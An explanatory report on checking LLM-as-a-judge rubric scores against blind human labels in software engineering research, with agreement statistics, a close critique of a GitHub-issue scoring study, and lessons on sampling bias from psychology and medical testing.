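# Checking LLM quality scores against blind human labels in software engineering research

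## Rubric scores and what it means to validate them

In software engineering research, a rubric is a written list of quality criteria with a description of what each score means. Each criterion is one quality, such as "the task is well scoped", and gets its own score. Researchers use rubrics to judge software artifacts, the texts and files that developers produce, such as bug reports, commit messages, code summaries and prompts. An LLM scorer is a large language model (LLM) that takes a prompt containing an artifact and the criteria, and returns a score for each criterion. The more common term in the literature is "LLM-as-a-judge", but it is broader. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also uses it for models that pick the better of two artifacts or rank a longer list.

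An invented example shows the parts. On GitHub, a site where developers keep code and discuss it, an issue is a post that reports a bug or asks for a feature. Suppose someone opens this one:

> **CSV export stops on big projects.** Exporting a project with more than about 500 files stops halfway with a timeout error. Smaller projects export fine. While fixing this, we should also rethink the export menu, which is confusing, and add Excel support.

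The scale and two criteria in this example follow Sayagh's *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025), the GitHub-issue study for short. The scale runs from 0 to 5, where 0 means missing, 1 poor, 2 weak, 3 acceptable, 4 good and 5 excellent. Clarity is whether the issue makes plain what needs solving, and scope is whether the work is small enough for one change, with no unrelated goals. The example issue explains what breaks, at what size, and what appears on the screen, but it bundles the bug with a menu redesign and a new file format. It seems fair to score it 4 for clarity and 1 for scope.

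Studies often split such scores into two groups at a cut-off, the lowest score that counts as high quality. With a cut-off of 4, this issue is a high-scored item for clarity and a low-scored item for scope. These terms describe only how the scorer rated the issue, not whether it is actually clear or badly scoped.

### Why researchers hand the scoring to a model

A person could score that issue on one criterion in a minute, but a study with 3,000 issues and 30 criteria needs 90,000 scores, which would take 1,500 hours at that rate. He et al. cite a survey in which 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, cost and practical knowledge it requires. Raters also get tired. Older automatic methods measure how closely a text resembles an ideal answer, so someone has to write the ideal answers first, and these methods handle qualities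 like usefulness poorly.

The use of LLMs as judges has spread fast in software engineering research. A literature search by He and colleagues, which ended in August 2025, found one paper with LLM judges from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from 2025. In *LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering*, Gomes, Selb and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in which LLMs did part of the research. In 11 of the 69 tasks they identified, the model scored, ranked or judged artifacts, for instance by grading commit messages on a 10-point scale.

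The same review gives reasons for caution. The drawbacks that researchers reported most often included wrong classifications and decisions, and results that changed with the wording of the prompt. Twenty-nine of the 50 papers reported no limitations at all. An LLM scorer returns a number whether or not the number is right. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), which used a model to classify software engineering research, states that language models do some annotation tasks well, but that this does not make their labels ground truth, the correct answers against which those labels would be graded.

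### Repeatable and wrong

A score is reliable if the same item gets the same score again, and valid if it reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Both terms come from measurement theory in the social sciences, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) ties them to two kinds of error. Random error reduces reliability by scattering the repeated scores of a single item, while systematic error reduces validity by pushing scores in the same direction every time.

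Suppose an LLM scorer's scope scores actually track length, so that short issues get a 5 and long ones a 1. The one-line issue "Rewrite login, payments and search" gets a 5 on all twenty runs. An issue that asks for a single corrected line but includes 600 words of pasted error log gets a 1 on all twenty runs. The scores are perfectly repeatable, but both are backwards. Averaging more runs can't correct them, because averaging only reduces random variation and these scores have none.

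Real judges come close to this. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models that had to choose the better of two answers. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect. They also showed every pair in both orders, so a judge with no position preference would pick the first answer half the time. Qwen's rate differed from half by 19 percentage points, a bias that the repeat runs did not reveal. A rubric scorer that sees one item at a time can't favor a position, but it can have other biases that repeat runs also fail to reveal.

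A judge can repeat its verdict on identical input, and even keep it when the input is reworded, yet still miss changes that should alter it. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims in two ways. Some edits changed only the wording, while others changed whether the claim overreached its evidence, with human annotators deciding which way. Across seven judges, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. The experiment concerns overclaiming in science, so the percentages may not hold for issues or commit messages.

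A score can be wrong even when the model is not at fault. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study meant to count falsehoods asserted by AI agents. Its judge looked for any statement incompatible with the facts, so it also counted agents who were merely reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges reproduced the error when the researchers scored their labels the original way, so agreement among several models would have looked like confirmation. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, make the general point that agreement among several judges does not prove any one of them valid.

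Reliability still matters. If a scorer gives an issue 1 on Monday and 5 on Tuesday, at least one of those scores is wrong. Reliability is also easy to test, because the test needs no human labels. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) therefore tests it first, and compares a judge with people only once the judge has proved consistent.

### Labels from people, and the numbers that compare them

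To test whether an LLM's scores are valid, researchers need to compare them with something outside the model. They use human judgements, called reference labels. Labelling is blind when people judge the items without seeing the LLM's scores or explanations. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, for example, two coders labelled the same 100 items without seeing the model's labels or each other's decisions.

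The word "reference" is deliberately more modest than "true" because human labels can be unreliable. Chehbouni and colleagues point to twenty years of human evaluation in language research in which instructions were often vague and the criteria were sometimes left undefined. If two raters understand "well scoped" differently, a model can agree with one and disagree with the other.

Now suppose a person blindly labels 100 issues for scope, and researchers set the labels beside the LLM's scores. The counts are invented.

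| | Person: high quality | Person: low quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LLM score 4–5** | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| **LLM score 0–3** | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

- **Precision** is the share of the items the LLM put in a group that the person also put there. For the high group it is 30 of 40, or 75%. For the low group it is 40 of 60, or 67%.
- **Recall** is the share of the items the person put in a group that the LLM also put there. For the high group, where it also goes by the name of sensitivity, it is 30 of 50, or 60%.
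- **Specificity** is the share of the items the person called low quality that the LLM also scored low: 40 of 50, or 80%.

The two agree on 70 issues out of 100. That sounds decent until one asks how often they would agree by luck. The LLM puts 40% of the issues in the high group and the person puts 50% there, so if they worked independently they would both choose "high" 20% of the time and both choose "low" 30% of the time. Chance alone gives 50% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room a pair of raters has covered:

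kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 70% observed agreement and 50% expected by chance, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The correction for chance matters most when most items fall into one group. If the person labels 90 of 100 issues badly scoped, a scorer that calls every issue badly scoped agrees with the person 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

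In *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write programs that find faults in code, three people labelled each item and the majority set the reference label. The LLM judge matched 556 of 600 reference labels, or 92.7%. Chance agreement was 50.6%, so kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.852. This correction matters when comparing agreement rates. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, two coders agreed on 65.9% of items when choosing among 22 research problems and on 86.4% when choosing among three research postures. The kappas, 0.624 and 0.680, are much closer together because two people rarely agree by chance when there are 22 options.

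Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more. Krippendorff's alpha also handles any number of raters and can account for the order of a scale, so that a 3 against a 4 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 5. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement.

Any of these measures can assess reliability or validity, depending on who the raters were. An alpha of 0.9 among three runs of one model is evidence of reliability, but only a comparison of the model with people is relevant to validity. The Qwen judge whose repeated runs agreed almost perfectly had a kappa of just 0.289 against the reference answers of JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively correct solutions.

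### Two directions of checking

Researchers can fill in a table like the one above by starting with either the human labels or the model's scores. To start with the labels, they run the model on items that people have already sorted and look at its scores. Norman and colleagues did this with MT-Bench, a public dataset containing 2,391 comparisons between answers, each with a human verdict. Because the human labels define the table's columns, researchers can calculate recall and specificity directly from them.

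The other way starts with the model's scores. The model scores the whole collection, then researchers pick some high-scored and some low-scored items and have people sort them without seeing the scores, as Sayagh did for GitHub issues. Reading across the table's rows then gives precision directly.

Starting with the model's scores is partly a matter of convenience. A researcher who has just written a new criterion for GitHub issues is unlikely to find issues that people have already sorted by it, but has the model's scores as soon as the scoring run ends. The scored issues also come from the data that the study will draw conclusions about. But the two procedures answer different questions, so they can give different results for the same scorer on the same 100 issues. In the invented table, starting with the issues the person judged high quality shows that the model scored 60% of them high.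 Starting with the issues the model scored high shows that the person judged 75% of them high quality. From here on, this report mainly covers checks that start with the model's scores.

### How often researchers validate their judges

The best count of how often papers validate LLM judges comes from a neighbouring field, natural language generation (NLG), which covers systems that write summaries, translations, dialogue and similar text. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed NLG research and found that 46% of the 2025 papers used LLM judges, up from under 1% before 2023. Only 16% of all the 2025 papers validated such judges against people, or roughly one in three of the papers that used them.

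Yang and colleagues collected 14,171 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Three LLMs read each paper and answered four yes-or-no questions, including whether it used LLM judges and whether it used human evaluation. The researchers took the majority answer and had another model verify it against the text. Restricting the set to the 30 most common generation tasks left 3,334 papers. Of these, 433 used both LLM judges and human evaluation, and another LLM pass found an explicit comparison of the two in 254. In about three quarters of the remaining 179, people and models rated at least one criterion in common. Their authors could probably have compared the ratings, but either did not or did not report it.

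These figures also come from LLM labels, which Yang and colleagues checked against human readings. On 110 papers that people also read, the models identified every paper that used LLM judges (recall 1.0) but flagged some that did not (precision 0.84), so the 46% may be slightly too high. To check the 16%, people read 72 papers that the model had marked as containing a comparison and 18 that it had marked as not containing one. They agreed with the model on 88.9% of these papers (kappa 0.67) but with one another on only 75.6% (kappa 0.45), which suggests that what counts as validation is unclear. The 16% is best read as an approximate share of papers that made any comparison, including those where the judge did badly.

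In 70 papers that people had annotated by hand, LLM judges' scores agreed moderately well with human ratings of overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower. This should concern rubric users, who score criteria one at a time.

All of this concerns language-generation research, not software engineering. Yang and colleagues deliberately excluded code generation because researchers can test code by running it. Their percentages don't measure how often software engineering researchers validate their scorers. Gomes and colleagues report only that validation strategies vary substantially across LLM-assisted software engineering studies.

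## A study that checked scores for 32 criteria on GitHub issues

Developers can assign a GitHub issue to Copilot, GitHub's AI coding agent. Copilot works on the code and opens a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews and either merges into the project or closes. Sayagh wanted to know which qualities of an issue are associated with a merged pull request. His answer depends heavily on an LLM scorer, so before using it he tested it for repeatability and then against blind human labels.

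The data came from AIDev, a large dataset of pull requests that AI agents wrote or helped to write. It covers five agents, but Sayagh could use only Copilot's work, because neither AIDev nor GitHub had the prompts for the other agents' pull requests. That left 3,180 pull requests with their issues. He also collected the comments under each issue and removed any posted after Copilot opened its pull request. Copilot didn't have those when it started, and some might have revealed how its attempt turned out.

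### One prompt, 32 scores

Sayagh drew the criteria from his own experience and from GitHub's advice on writing issues for Copilot, then used GPT-5 to refine the wording. The criteria fall into five categories.

| Category | Criteria | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition and understanding | 10 | Scope: "Is the work small enough for one automated change and free of unrelated goals?" |
| Acceptance and validation | 2 | Validation guidance: "Does the issue describe how to verify correctness of the change" |
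| Implementation and technical context | 11 | Navigation hints, such as function names that are easy to search for |
| Risk and quality awareness | 5 | Sensitive tasks: "Does the issue identify any security, privacy, or safety implications" |
| Traceability and completeness | 4 | Traceability: references to related issues, pull requests or documentation |

Every criterion uses the same six words, from "missing" at 0 to "excellent" at 5. The prompt doesn't explain what separates an "acceptable" scope from a "good" one. The words also don't suit every criterion. An issue can have missing reproduction steps, but it's hard to say what missing "contradiction avoidance" would be. For a risk criterion such as sensitive tasks, a 0 may not be a fault in the issue. A request to fix a typo, for example, has no security implications to mention.

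The scorer was GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, at its "high" reasoning setting, which lets it reason longer before answering. Each prompt contained one issue's title, description and comments, followed by all 32 criteria. Sayagh instructed the model to judge whether an AI agent could carry out the work without further clarification, and not to reward long narrative. GPT-5-mini returned all 32 scores in a single reply, with a total out of 160, a verdict on whether the issue was ready for an agent, and a paragraph of feedback. Sayagh ran this three times and took the majority score for each criterion.

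With 3,180 issues, that comes to 9,540 replies and about 305,000 scores. Asking about one criterion at a time would have taken 32 times as many replies, but asking about them together may have made the scores less accurate. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether long outputs from AI agents met written requirements, and found that putting several requirements in one prompt was more efficient but less accurate.

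Scores in one reply can also affect each other, because the LLM generates the later ones with the earlier ones in its context. Sayagh's data are consistent with this. Before fitting a model to predict merging, he removed features that had a correlation above 0.7 with another feature, which left only 16 of the 32 criteria. The scores may overlap because clear issues also tend to be complete and well organized, or because GPT-5-mini's scores reflect one overall rating of the issue, but Sayagh did not test these explanations.

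### How far three runs agreed

Sayagh calculated Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs for each criterion. He rated agreement as strong (an alpha of 0.8 or more) for 23 criteria, moderate (0.67 to 0.79) for 6, and poor (below 0.67) for 3.

Alpha, which measures agreement between runs, was highest for traceability (0.93) and lowest for sensitive tasks (0.37). Sayagh prints these as 93.49% and 37.2%, but an alpha is not the share of issues on which the runs agreed. His explanation is that the model can score traceability just by looking for links and references. Recognizing a sensitive task requires information about what counts as sensitive in that project, and the model was given only the issue. This seems plausible, though he didn't test it by supplying the missing context.

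These are good figures for an LLM scorer. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each on several kinds of judgement. When the models labelled summaries as consistent or inconsistent with an article, their alphas were 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79. When they picked the better of two chatbot conversations, the most stable model had an alpha of only 0.56 and gave the same verdict on all three runs in 61.3% of cases. When they rated summaries from 1 to 5, two of the models were stable for coherence but very unstable for fluency, so GPT-5-mini is not the only model whose stability varies widely between criteria.

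A long rubric in one prompt doesn't necessarily make an LLM judge inconsistent either. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), the prompt contained around a hundred yes-or-no items about a financial report, and 90.99% of the answers were the same in all three runs. GPT-5-mini's task was harder in one respect, because six possible scores leave more room for disagreement than two.

Sayagh then measured the gap between the highest and lowest of the three scores in cases where the runs differed. The median gap was one point, and the average ranged from 1.02 for overall coherence to 1.75 for contradiction avoidance. He summarizes the disagreement as "only" one point, which is accurate for the typical case but understates the disagreement on contradiction avoidance. The upper quartile there was 3, so at least a quarter of the disagreements spanned three points or more. Whether an issue contradicts itself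 is a yes-or-no question, and 97.7% of issues scored 5 on this criterion. Presumably, an issue occasionally lost several points for a contradiction in one run and none in the others.

Even a one-point gap between runs can matter, because Sayagh later splits every criterion at a cut-off of 4. An issue that scores 3 in one run and 4 in another falls into different groups, which doesn't happen with scores of 1 and 2. He reports how large the gaps were, but not how many crossed the cut-off.

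A one-point difference also lowers alpha a lot when nearly all the scores lie within one point of each other. Suppose two runs score the same 100 issues as 0 or 1 and differ on 6 of them. If each run gives half the issues a 1, alpha is 0.88. If each run gives only 7 issues a 1, alpha is 0.54. Alpha measures disagreement relative to what would be expected by chance, which is much lower in the second case, so the same six disagreements reduce alpha more.

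Something similar could explain why sensitive tasks had an alpha of 0.37 even though typical gaps were one point. The low alpha would still be a problem. If most issues get a 0 and a few get a 1, researchers comparing issues need to know which ones get a 1, and that would vary between runs.

Krippendorff's alpha can take the order of a scale into account or ignore it. Haldar and Hockenmaier ignored order for yes-or-no labels and used it for 1–5 ratings. Sayagh doesn't say which he did for his 0–5 scores, and his alphas could be rather different under the other choice.

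### What a majority vote can repair

Taking a majority vote over runs is called self-consistency. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for reasoning problems. A model works through the same problem several times, and the most common final answer is chosen. The idea is that correct lines of reasoning agree on an answer more often than faulty ones do.

If an issue truly belongs in the high group, and each run has an independent 80% chance of putting it there, a majority vote of three runs is right 89.6% of the time. That is the chance that all three runs are right (0.8³ = 51.2%) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%). The vote therefore cuts the error rate by about half, from 20% to 10.4%.

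If each run scores an issue correctly only 10% of the time, the same calculation shows that the majority vote is correct only 2.8% of the time. Voting favors the score the model usually gives an issue, so it helps only when that score is right. If all three runs wrongly score an issue's scope as large because it contains a long error log, the majority score will be wrong too.

Peng and colleagues found that majority voting made their judges more reliable overall, with smaller gains from each extra vote.

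The gains from majority voting can be modest even when judges are quite unstable. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared single runs with a majority of three on the summary-labelling task, using balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Their best judge rose from 79.4% to 80.6%, so its runs must have shared most of their errors. The other judges gained 2.3 and 2.5 percentage points. Turning off random sampling made the best judge's answers almost perfectly repeatable but did not improve its accuracy, which was 79.2%.

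For Sayagh's scorer, this means that the majority vote had the least effect where the runs agreed most. When all three runs give the same score, the vote keeps that score even if it is wrong. The vote could make more difference for sensitive tasks, where the runs often disagreed.

Sayagh is somewhat reassured by how the three runs disagreed. Depending on the criterion, 85.43% to 98.34% of disagreements had two runs on one score and a single run on another. He infers that a simple vote would usually reflect agreement between at least two runs, which is true. But quite noisy scoring produces the same pattern. If every run gave an issue a 3 with a probability of 80%, a 2 with 10% and a 4 with 10%, the runs would differ almost half the time, and 90% of those disagreements would be two against one. This would hold whether the issue deserved a 3 or a 0, so the pattern doesn't show that the majority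 score is correct. It does rule out pure guessing among the six scores, which would produce two-against-one splits in only 43% of disagreements.

In the remaining disagreements, up to 14.57% for one criterion, all three runs gave different scores, so there was no majority. Sayagh gives no rule for these cases. Other studies avoid the problem by averaging the scores. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), for example, two models scored each response three times on a 0–100 scale, and the final score was the mean.

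Three different models would probably have been better than three runs of one, but by less than one might hope. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often different LLM judges make the same mistakes. In its main panel of ten, the errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. Among the most accurate models, the correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, even when they came from different companies. Three runs of GPT-5-mini share both their training and their prompt, so their errors probably overlap at least as much as those of different models.

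### Sorting ten issues at a time

After the repeated runs, Sayagh turned to human judgement. He considered it too hard to decide by hand whether an issue deserved exactly a 2 or a 3, so he tested only whether the scorer could tell high-quality issues from low-quality ones. He counted a majority score of 4 or 5 as high and 0 to 3 as low, which put issues that GPT-5-mini rated "acceptable" in the low group.

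1. For each criterion, take five high-scored issues and five low-scored ones.
2. Sort the ten by hand into a high-quality and a low-quality group for that criterion, without looking at the scores.
3. Compare the two sortings.
4. If at least four of the ten issues landed in different groups, sort the same ten again, without looking at the scores or at the labels from the first round.

Ten issues for each of 32 criteria make 320 judgements. Sayagh calls them 320 manually studied issues, but there could be fewer distinct issues, since one issue can come up under several criteria.

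He reports that the errors always came in pairs, one in each direction. This implies a forced split, a labelling task in which a fixed number of items must go in each group, here five and five. Suppose the scorer rated issues A to E high for scope and F to J low, and the person puts F in the high group. That group has only five places, so the person has to move one of A to E to the low group. The scores and labels then match on four of the five issues in each group, which is why a single precision figure covers both.

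Sayagh gives enough detail to rebuild the totals.

| Swapped pairs in a criterion | Criteria after first round | Criteria after second round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 16 |
| One | 13 | 14 |
| Two | 6 | 2 |
| Three | 1 | 0 |
| **Total swapped pairs** | **28** | **18** |
| **Precision in each group** | **132/160 = 82.5%** | **142/160 = 88.75%** |

The first-round total is 13 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 28 pairs, so 28 of the 160 issues in each group were on the wrong side. Sayagh reports a precision of 83.12% for this round, which would fit 133 correct out of 160. But he also gives the counts as 132 and 28, which make 82.5%. This looks like an error of one issue, too small to matter. The second-round figure matches its counts.

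Of the seven criteria that Sayagh sorted a second time, four became clean, one ended with a single swapped pair and two ended with two pairs. This follows from the table because the other criteria were not sorted again, so the 12 that were already clean must be among the final 16 clean criteria, and the 13 with one swapped pair must be among the final 14 with one pair. Together, the seven went from 15 swapped pairs to 5, and their precision rose from 20 of 35 in each group (57%) to 30 of 35 (86%). Sorting ten issues at random into two groups of five would give 50% on average, so the first-round labels on these criteria matched the scores only slightly better than chance.

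GPT-5-mini's scores were the same in both rounds, so the entire rise from 82.5% to 88.75% came from changes in the human labels. At least 20 of the 70 labels on those seven criteria must have changed. Perhaps the first sorting was careless and the second was better, or perhaps the criteria were hard to apply and a third sorting would have changed more labels. In either case, only criteria with many mismatches were sorted again, so the second sorting could raise the figure far more than it could lower it.

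### What Sayagh concluded, and who did the labelling

Sayagh concludes that 88.75% is "high enough to rely on LLMs for evaluating Github issues" and then uses the majority scores for his whole analysis, including those for sensitive tasks. When he introduces the study's main results, he gives 88.75% but not the first-round figure, which appears only in the detailed account of the check.

The figure pools all 32 criteria. After the second round, the precision for a single criterion could be 100%, 80% or 60%, and Sayagh doesn't say which criteria were at each level. Scope is one of the most important criteria in his findings on merging, but readers can't look up the result for its ten issues. They also can't tell whether the three criteria with poor alphas were among the seven that needed a second sorting. If they were, the wording of those criteria may have made them hard to apply, for both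 the model and the person; if not, some of the most repeatable scores were among those that differed from a person's judgment.

In his section on threats to validity, Sayagh acknowledges that the results may not carry over to agents other than Copilot, that 32 criteria don't cover everything that makes an issue good, and that scoring with LLMs "can introduce some inaccuracies". He responds to the last concern that he tested the scores for consistency and accuracy, and that the remaining inconsistencies are small, usually involve one run disagreeing with the other two, and "can be solved by self-consistency". Self-consistency deals with random error, but the 18 swapped pairs remained after the vote. He doesn't discuss possible errors in the human labels, or the fact that each criterion's check used only ten issues.

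Sayagh is the paper's only author and mentions no second labeller. He writes "we" throughout, but many researchers do that when they publish alone, so it's unclear how many people sorted the issues. He also reports no agreement rate between people, so we can't tell whether 88.75% is close to the rate at which two careful readers would agree or well below it. Peng and colleagues had two groups label every item independently. The groups agreed on 90.4% of the items, with a kappa of 0.808, even after the researchers had removed requirements that depended on subjective preference. Their task was different from sorting GitHub issues, but their result shows that people can disagree on about a tenth of the labels in a carefully run project.

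Sayagh used a second labeller in another study, *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which he wrote with Mahmoud Abujadallah and Ali Arabat. Two of the authors independently read 306 pull requests and labelled why developers had rejected them. Using two labellers takes more time, but it shows where people disagree.

There doesn't seem to be a later version of the GitHub-issue study, which could have added the missing details. Mohammed Sayagh's staff page at the École de technologie supérieure in Montreal, *Mohammed Sayagh* (ÉTS, 2025), now lists several of his 2026 papers, but none of them is a journal or conference version of this study. Sayagh mentions a replication package on GitHub but doesn't say in the paper whether it contains the manual labels. A second person with access to the 320 items and their labels could sort the items again and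 calculate human–human agreement for each criterion.

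## Choosing which scored items people will check

For each criterion, Sayagh sorted ten of his 3,180 scored issues. Another ten could have given a different result, partly by chance. The way researchers choose items for labelling can also make the same scorer look nearly perfect or mediocre.

### One scorer, several samples

Suppose an LLM has scored a large collection of issues for scope, with a cut-off of 4. The table gives invented figures for how common each score is and how often a careful person would put issues with that score on the same side of the cut-off as the LLM did.

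| Score | Share of issues | Scorer picks the right side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 99% |
| 1 | 10% | 99% |
| 2 | 20% | 95% |
| 3 | 30% | 70% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 10% | 99% |

Weighting each accuracy by its share of the collection gives an overall accuracy of 84.7%. The scorer is least accurate at scores 3 and 4, but it may be no worse at judging middling issues than terrible ones, because a one-point error lowers accuracy here only if it crosses the cut-off.

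The simplest way to check this scorer is with a random sample, drawn without regard to the scores. On average the result will be 84.7%. High-scored and low-scored issues will also appear in about their true proportions, so researchers can calculate precision, recall and specificity without any adjustment. But if one group is rare, the sample may contain too few of its issues to support conclusions about that group. For example, if only 1% of issues are high-scored, a random sample of 100 will contain about one of them.

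Taking equal numbers from each side of the cut-off solves that problem. If researchers draw at random within each side, they get the right precision for both groups, here 83% for the high group and 85% for the low group. But recall will be too high unless they reweight the sample before calculating it. In the whole collection, the scorer finds 71% of the issues that a person would call high quality. In a half-and-half sample, it would seem to find 85%, because the ones it misses are all among the low-scored issues, which make up 70% of the collection but only half of the sample.

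A third option is to check only the clearest cases, those with scores of 0, 1 and 5. The scorer is right on 99% of these issues, but they make up only 30% of the collection, and it is right on only 79% of the rest. Checking only the 3s and 4s would instead give an accuracy of 72%.

Finally, researchers can sample issues from every score band, as the ES-Trace study (discussed later) did. Of the four methods, only this one is sure to show where on the scale the scorer goes wrong. But if every band contributes the same number of issues, a plain average of the results is misleading. Here it would be 89.5%, because the 3s make up a sixth of the sample but 30% of the collection. Researchers therefore need to weight each band's result by its share of the collection.

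| Sample | Average result | What it estimates without reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.7% | Agreement, precision, recall and specificity, but poorly for rare groups |
| Equal numbers from each side | 84.2% | Precision for each group |
| Only scores 0, 1 and 5 | 99% | Agreement at those scores |
| Equal numbers from every score | 89.5% | Agreement at each score |

### Extreme groups in psychology

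Psychologists have been comparing people from the two ends of a scale for over a century. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, mention an early case from 1900, when Alfred Binet took the five children considered most intelligent and the six considered least intelligent from a class of 32 and compared them on tasks such as remembering digits. The main attraction is cost, since one measure is often cheap and the other expensive. With a fixed number of expensive measurements, researchers have the best chance of detecting a link between the two measures if they use them on people with extreme scores on the cheap one. Checking an LLM scorer is similar because the scores are cheap and the human labels are expensive.

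Checking only items with extreme scores makes the link between LLM scores and human labels look stronger than it is. If two normally distributed measures have a correlation of 0.50, keeping only the top and bottom quarters of people on one of them raises the correlation to about 0.62. Preacher and colleagues therefore advise against treating such a figure as the size of the effect in the population. They repeat a warning from 1961 that extreme groups can show whether a linear effect exists, but not how strong it is. Similarly, checking items that an LLM scored 0, 1 or 5 can show that its scores are related to scope, but not how often they are right.

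The design also assumes that the pattern at the ends of the scale continues through the middle. A scorer that correctly identified very poor and excellent issues but gave the rest a random 2, 3 or 4 would do very well on an extreme-groups check.

Preacher and colleagues show that middle scores on psychological questionnaires are usually no less reliable than extreme ones. In their worked example, a scale with 15 items of about average difficulty measured people in the middle most precisely. LLM scores may behave differently, but researchers would have to show that before using low reliability as a reason to leave out the 3s.

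Extreme groups still have a use. *Extreme Groups Designs* (Preacher, 2015) suggests that they may be best suited to pilot studies, which use a small sample to find out whether something deserves a closer look. Ten very clear issues would make a good first test of a new criterion, because if the scorer can't sort those, there is little point in labelling a hundred harder ones.

### Spectrum bias in medical testing

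Diagnostic testing in medicine is a closer parallel. A test sorts patients into two groups, and researchers check the sorting against a better method. In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a test can get "falsely high values" unless the study includes a broad enough range of both sick and healthy people, a problem later called spectrum bias. They thought that avoiding this problem and a related one might have prevented the early optimism about two tests that later disappointed, including one for carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker for cancer.

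*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a pregnancy test tried out at an antenatal clinic. Nearly all the women there are either clearly pregnant or friends and relatives who very likely aren't. The test would look more accurate there than in the wider community, which includes women in the first days of pregnancy. In a simulation where 20% of people had a disease, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95%. With the same share of sick people but fewer people close to the diagnostic threshold, sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99%.

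Such differences also affect precision. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical doctor who reads two studies of a test for bacterial infection. In the first, which compared infected hospital patients with orthopaedic patients, sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. In the second, which tested the general population, they were 72% and 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients are infected, the first study implies that 78% of positive results are correct, and the second implies 50%.

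The size of the effect in real studies is much less certain. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) compared 487 studies of medical tests using the diagnostic odds ratio, a single number that rises with both sensitivity and specificity. The ratio was 4.9 times as high in studies of severe cases and healthy people as in studies of ordinary groups of patients. But only five studies were of the first kind, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3. The overestimate was large for a test that detects a type of bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. This evidence does not support applying a standard discount to every result from clear cases.

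*Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a 2020 textbook chapter by Thomas Newman and Michael Kohn, describes how the choice of cases can distort accuracy figures. Leaving out intermediate or ambiguous cases inflates all the figures, including the predictive values (positive predictive value is the medical term for precision). Checking a larger share of the positive results than of the negative ones inflates sensitivity and lowers specificity, but it doesn't change the predictive values if the checked patients resemble the unchecked patients with the same result. So a researcher who checks five high-scored and five low-scored issues can get a fair estimate of precision by drawing them at random from each group, but not by picking the five best and the five worst.

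### Where the GitHub issues fell on the scale

Sayagh's low group includes the 3s, so his design doesn't test only extreme scores. With the invented distribution above, about two of every five low-scored issues drawn at random would be 3s. He also compares merge rates between the same two groups, so the check covers the distinction that those results depend on.

However, he doesn't say how he picked the five issues on each side. On some criteria, the real scores were so lopsided that even a random draw would mostly produce easy comparisons.

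The performance awareness criterion measures whether an issue mentions things like latency or efficiency targets. GPT-5-mini gave 92.8% of issues a 0 and fewer than 2% a 3 or higher. Only 21 issues were in the high group. If Sayagh drew five low-scored issues at random, there was about a 71% chance that all five were 0s and at most a 7% chance that they included a 3. The person sorting them would mostly have to tell issues that discuss performance well from issues that don't mention it, and might sort many of them correctly by searching for the word "slow". Ten correct answers would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the scorer can tell a 3 from a 4.

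A random sample of all issues would have been worse, because a sample of 100 would contain no high-scored issue about half the time. Medical researchers face the same difficulty with rare conditions. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues explain in *Revisiting the place of diagnostic case-control studies* that hearing loss was so rare that they had to recruit children with and without it separately to evaluate a school screening test, even though they knew this risks spectrum bias.

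Only 21 issues scored high, so Sayagh could have labelled all of them instead of a sample. This would have been worthwhile because their merge rate was 33.77 percentage points lower than that of the rest, one of the strangest results in the study. He looked through all their pull requests for a reason and found no clear one. He doesn't report whether the 21 issues really described performance well.

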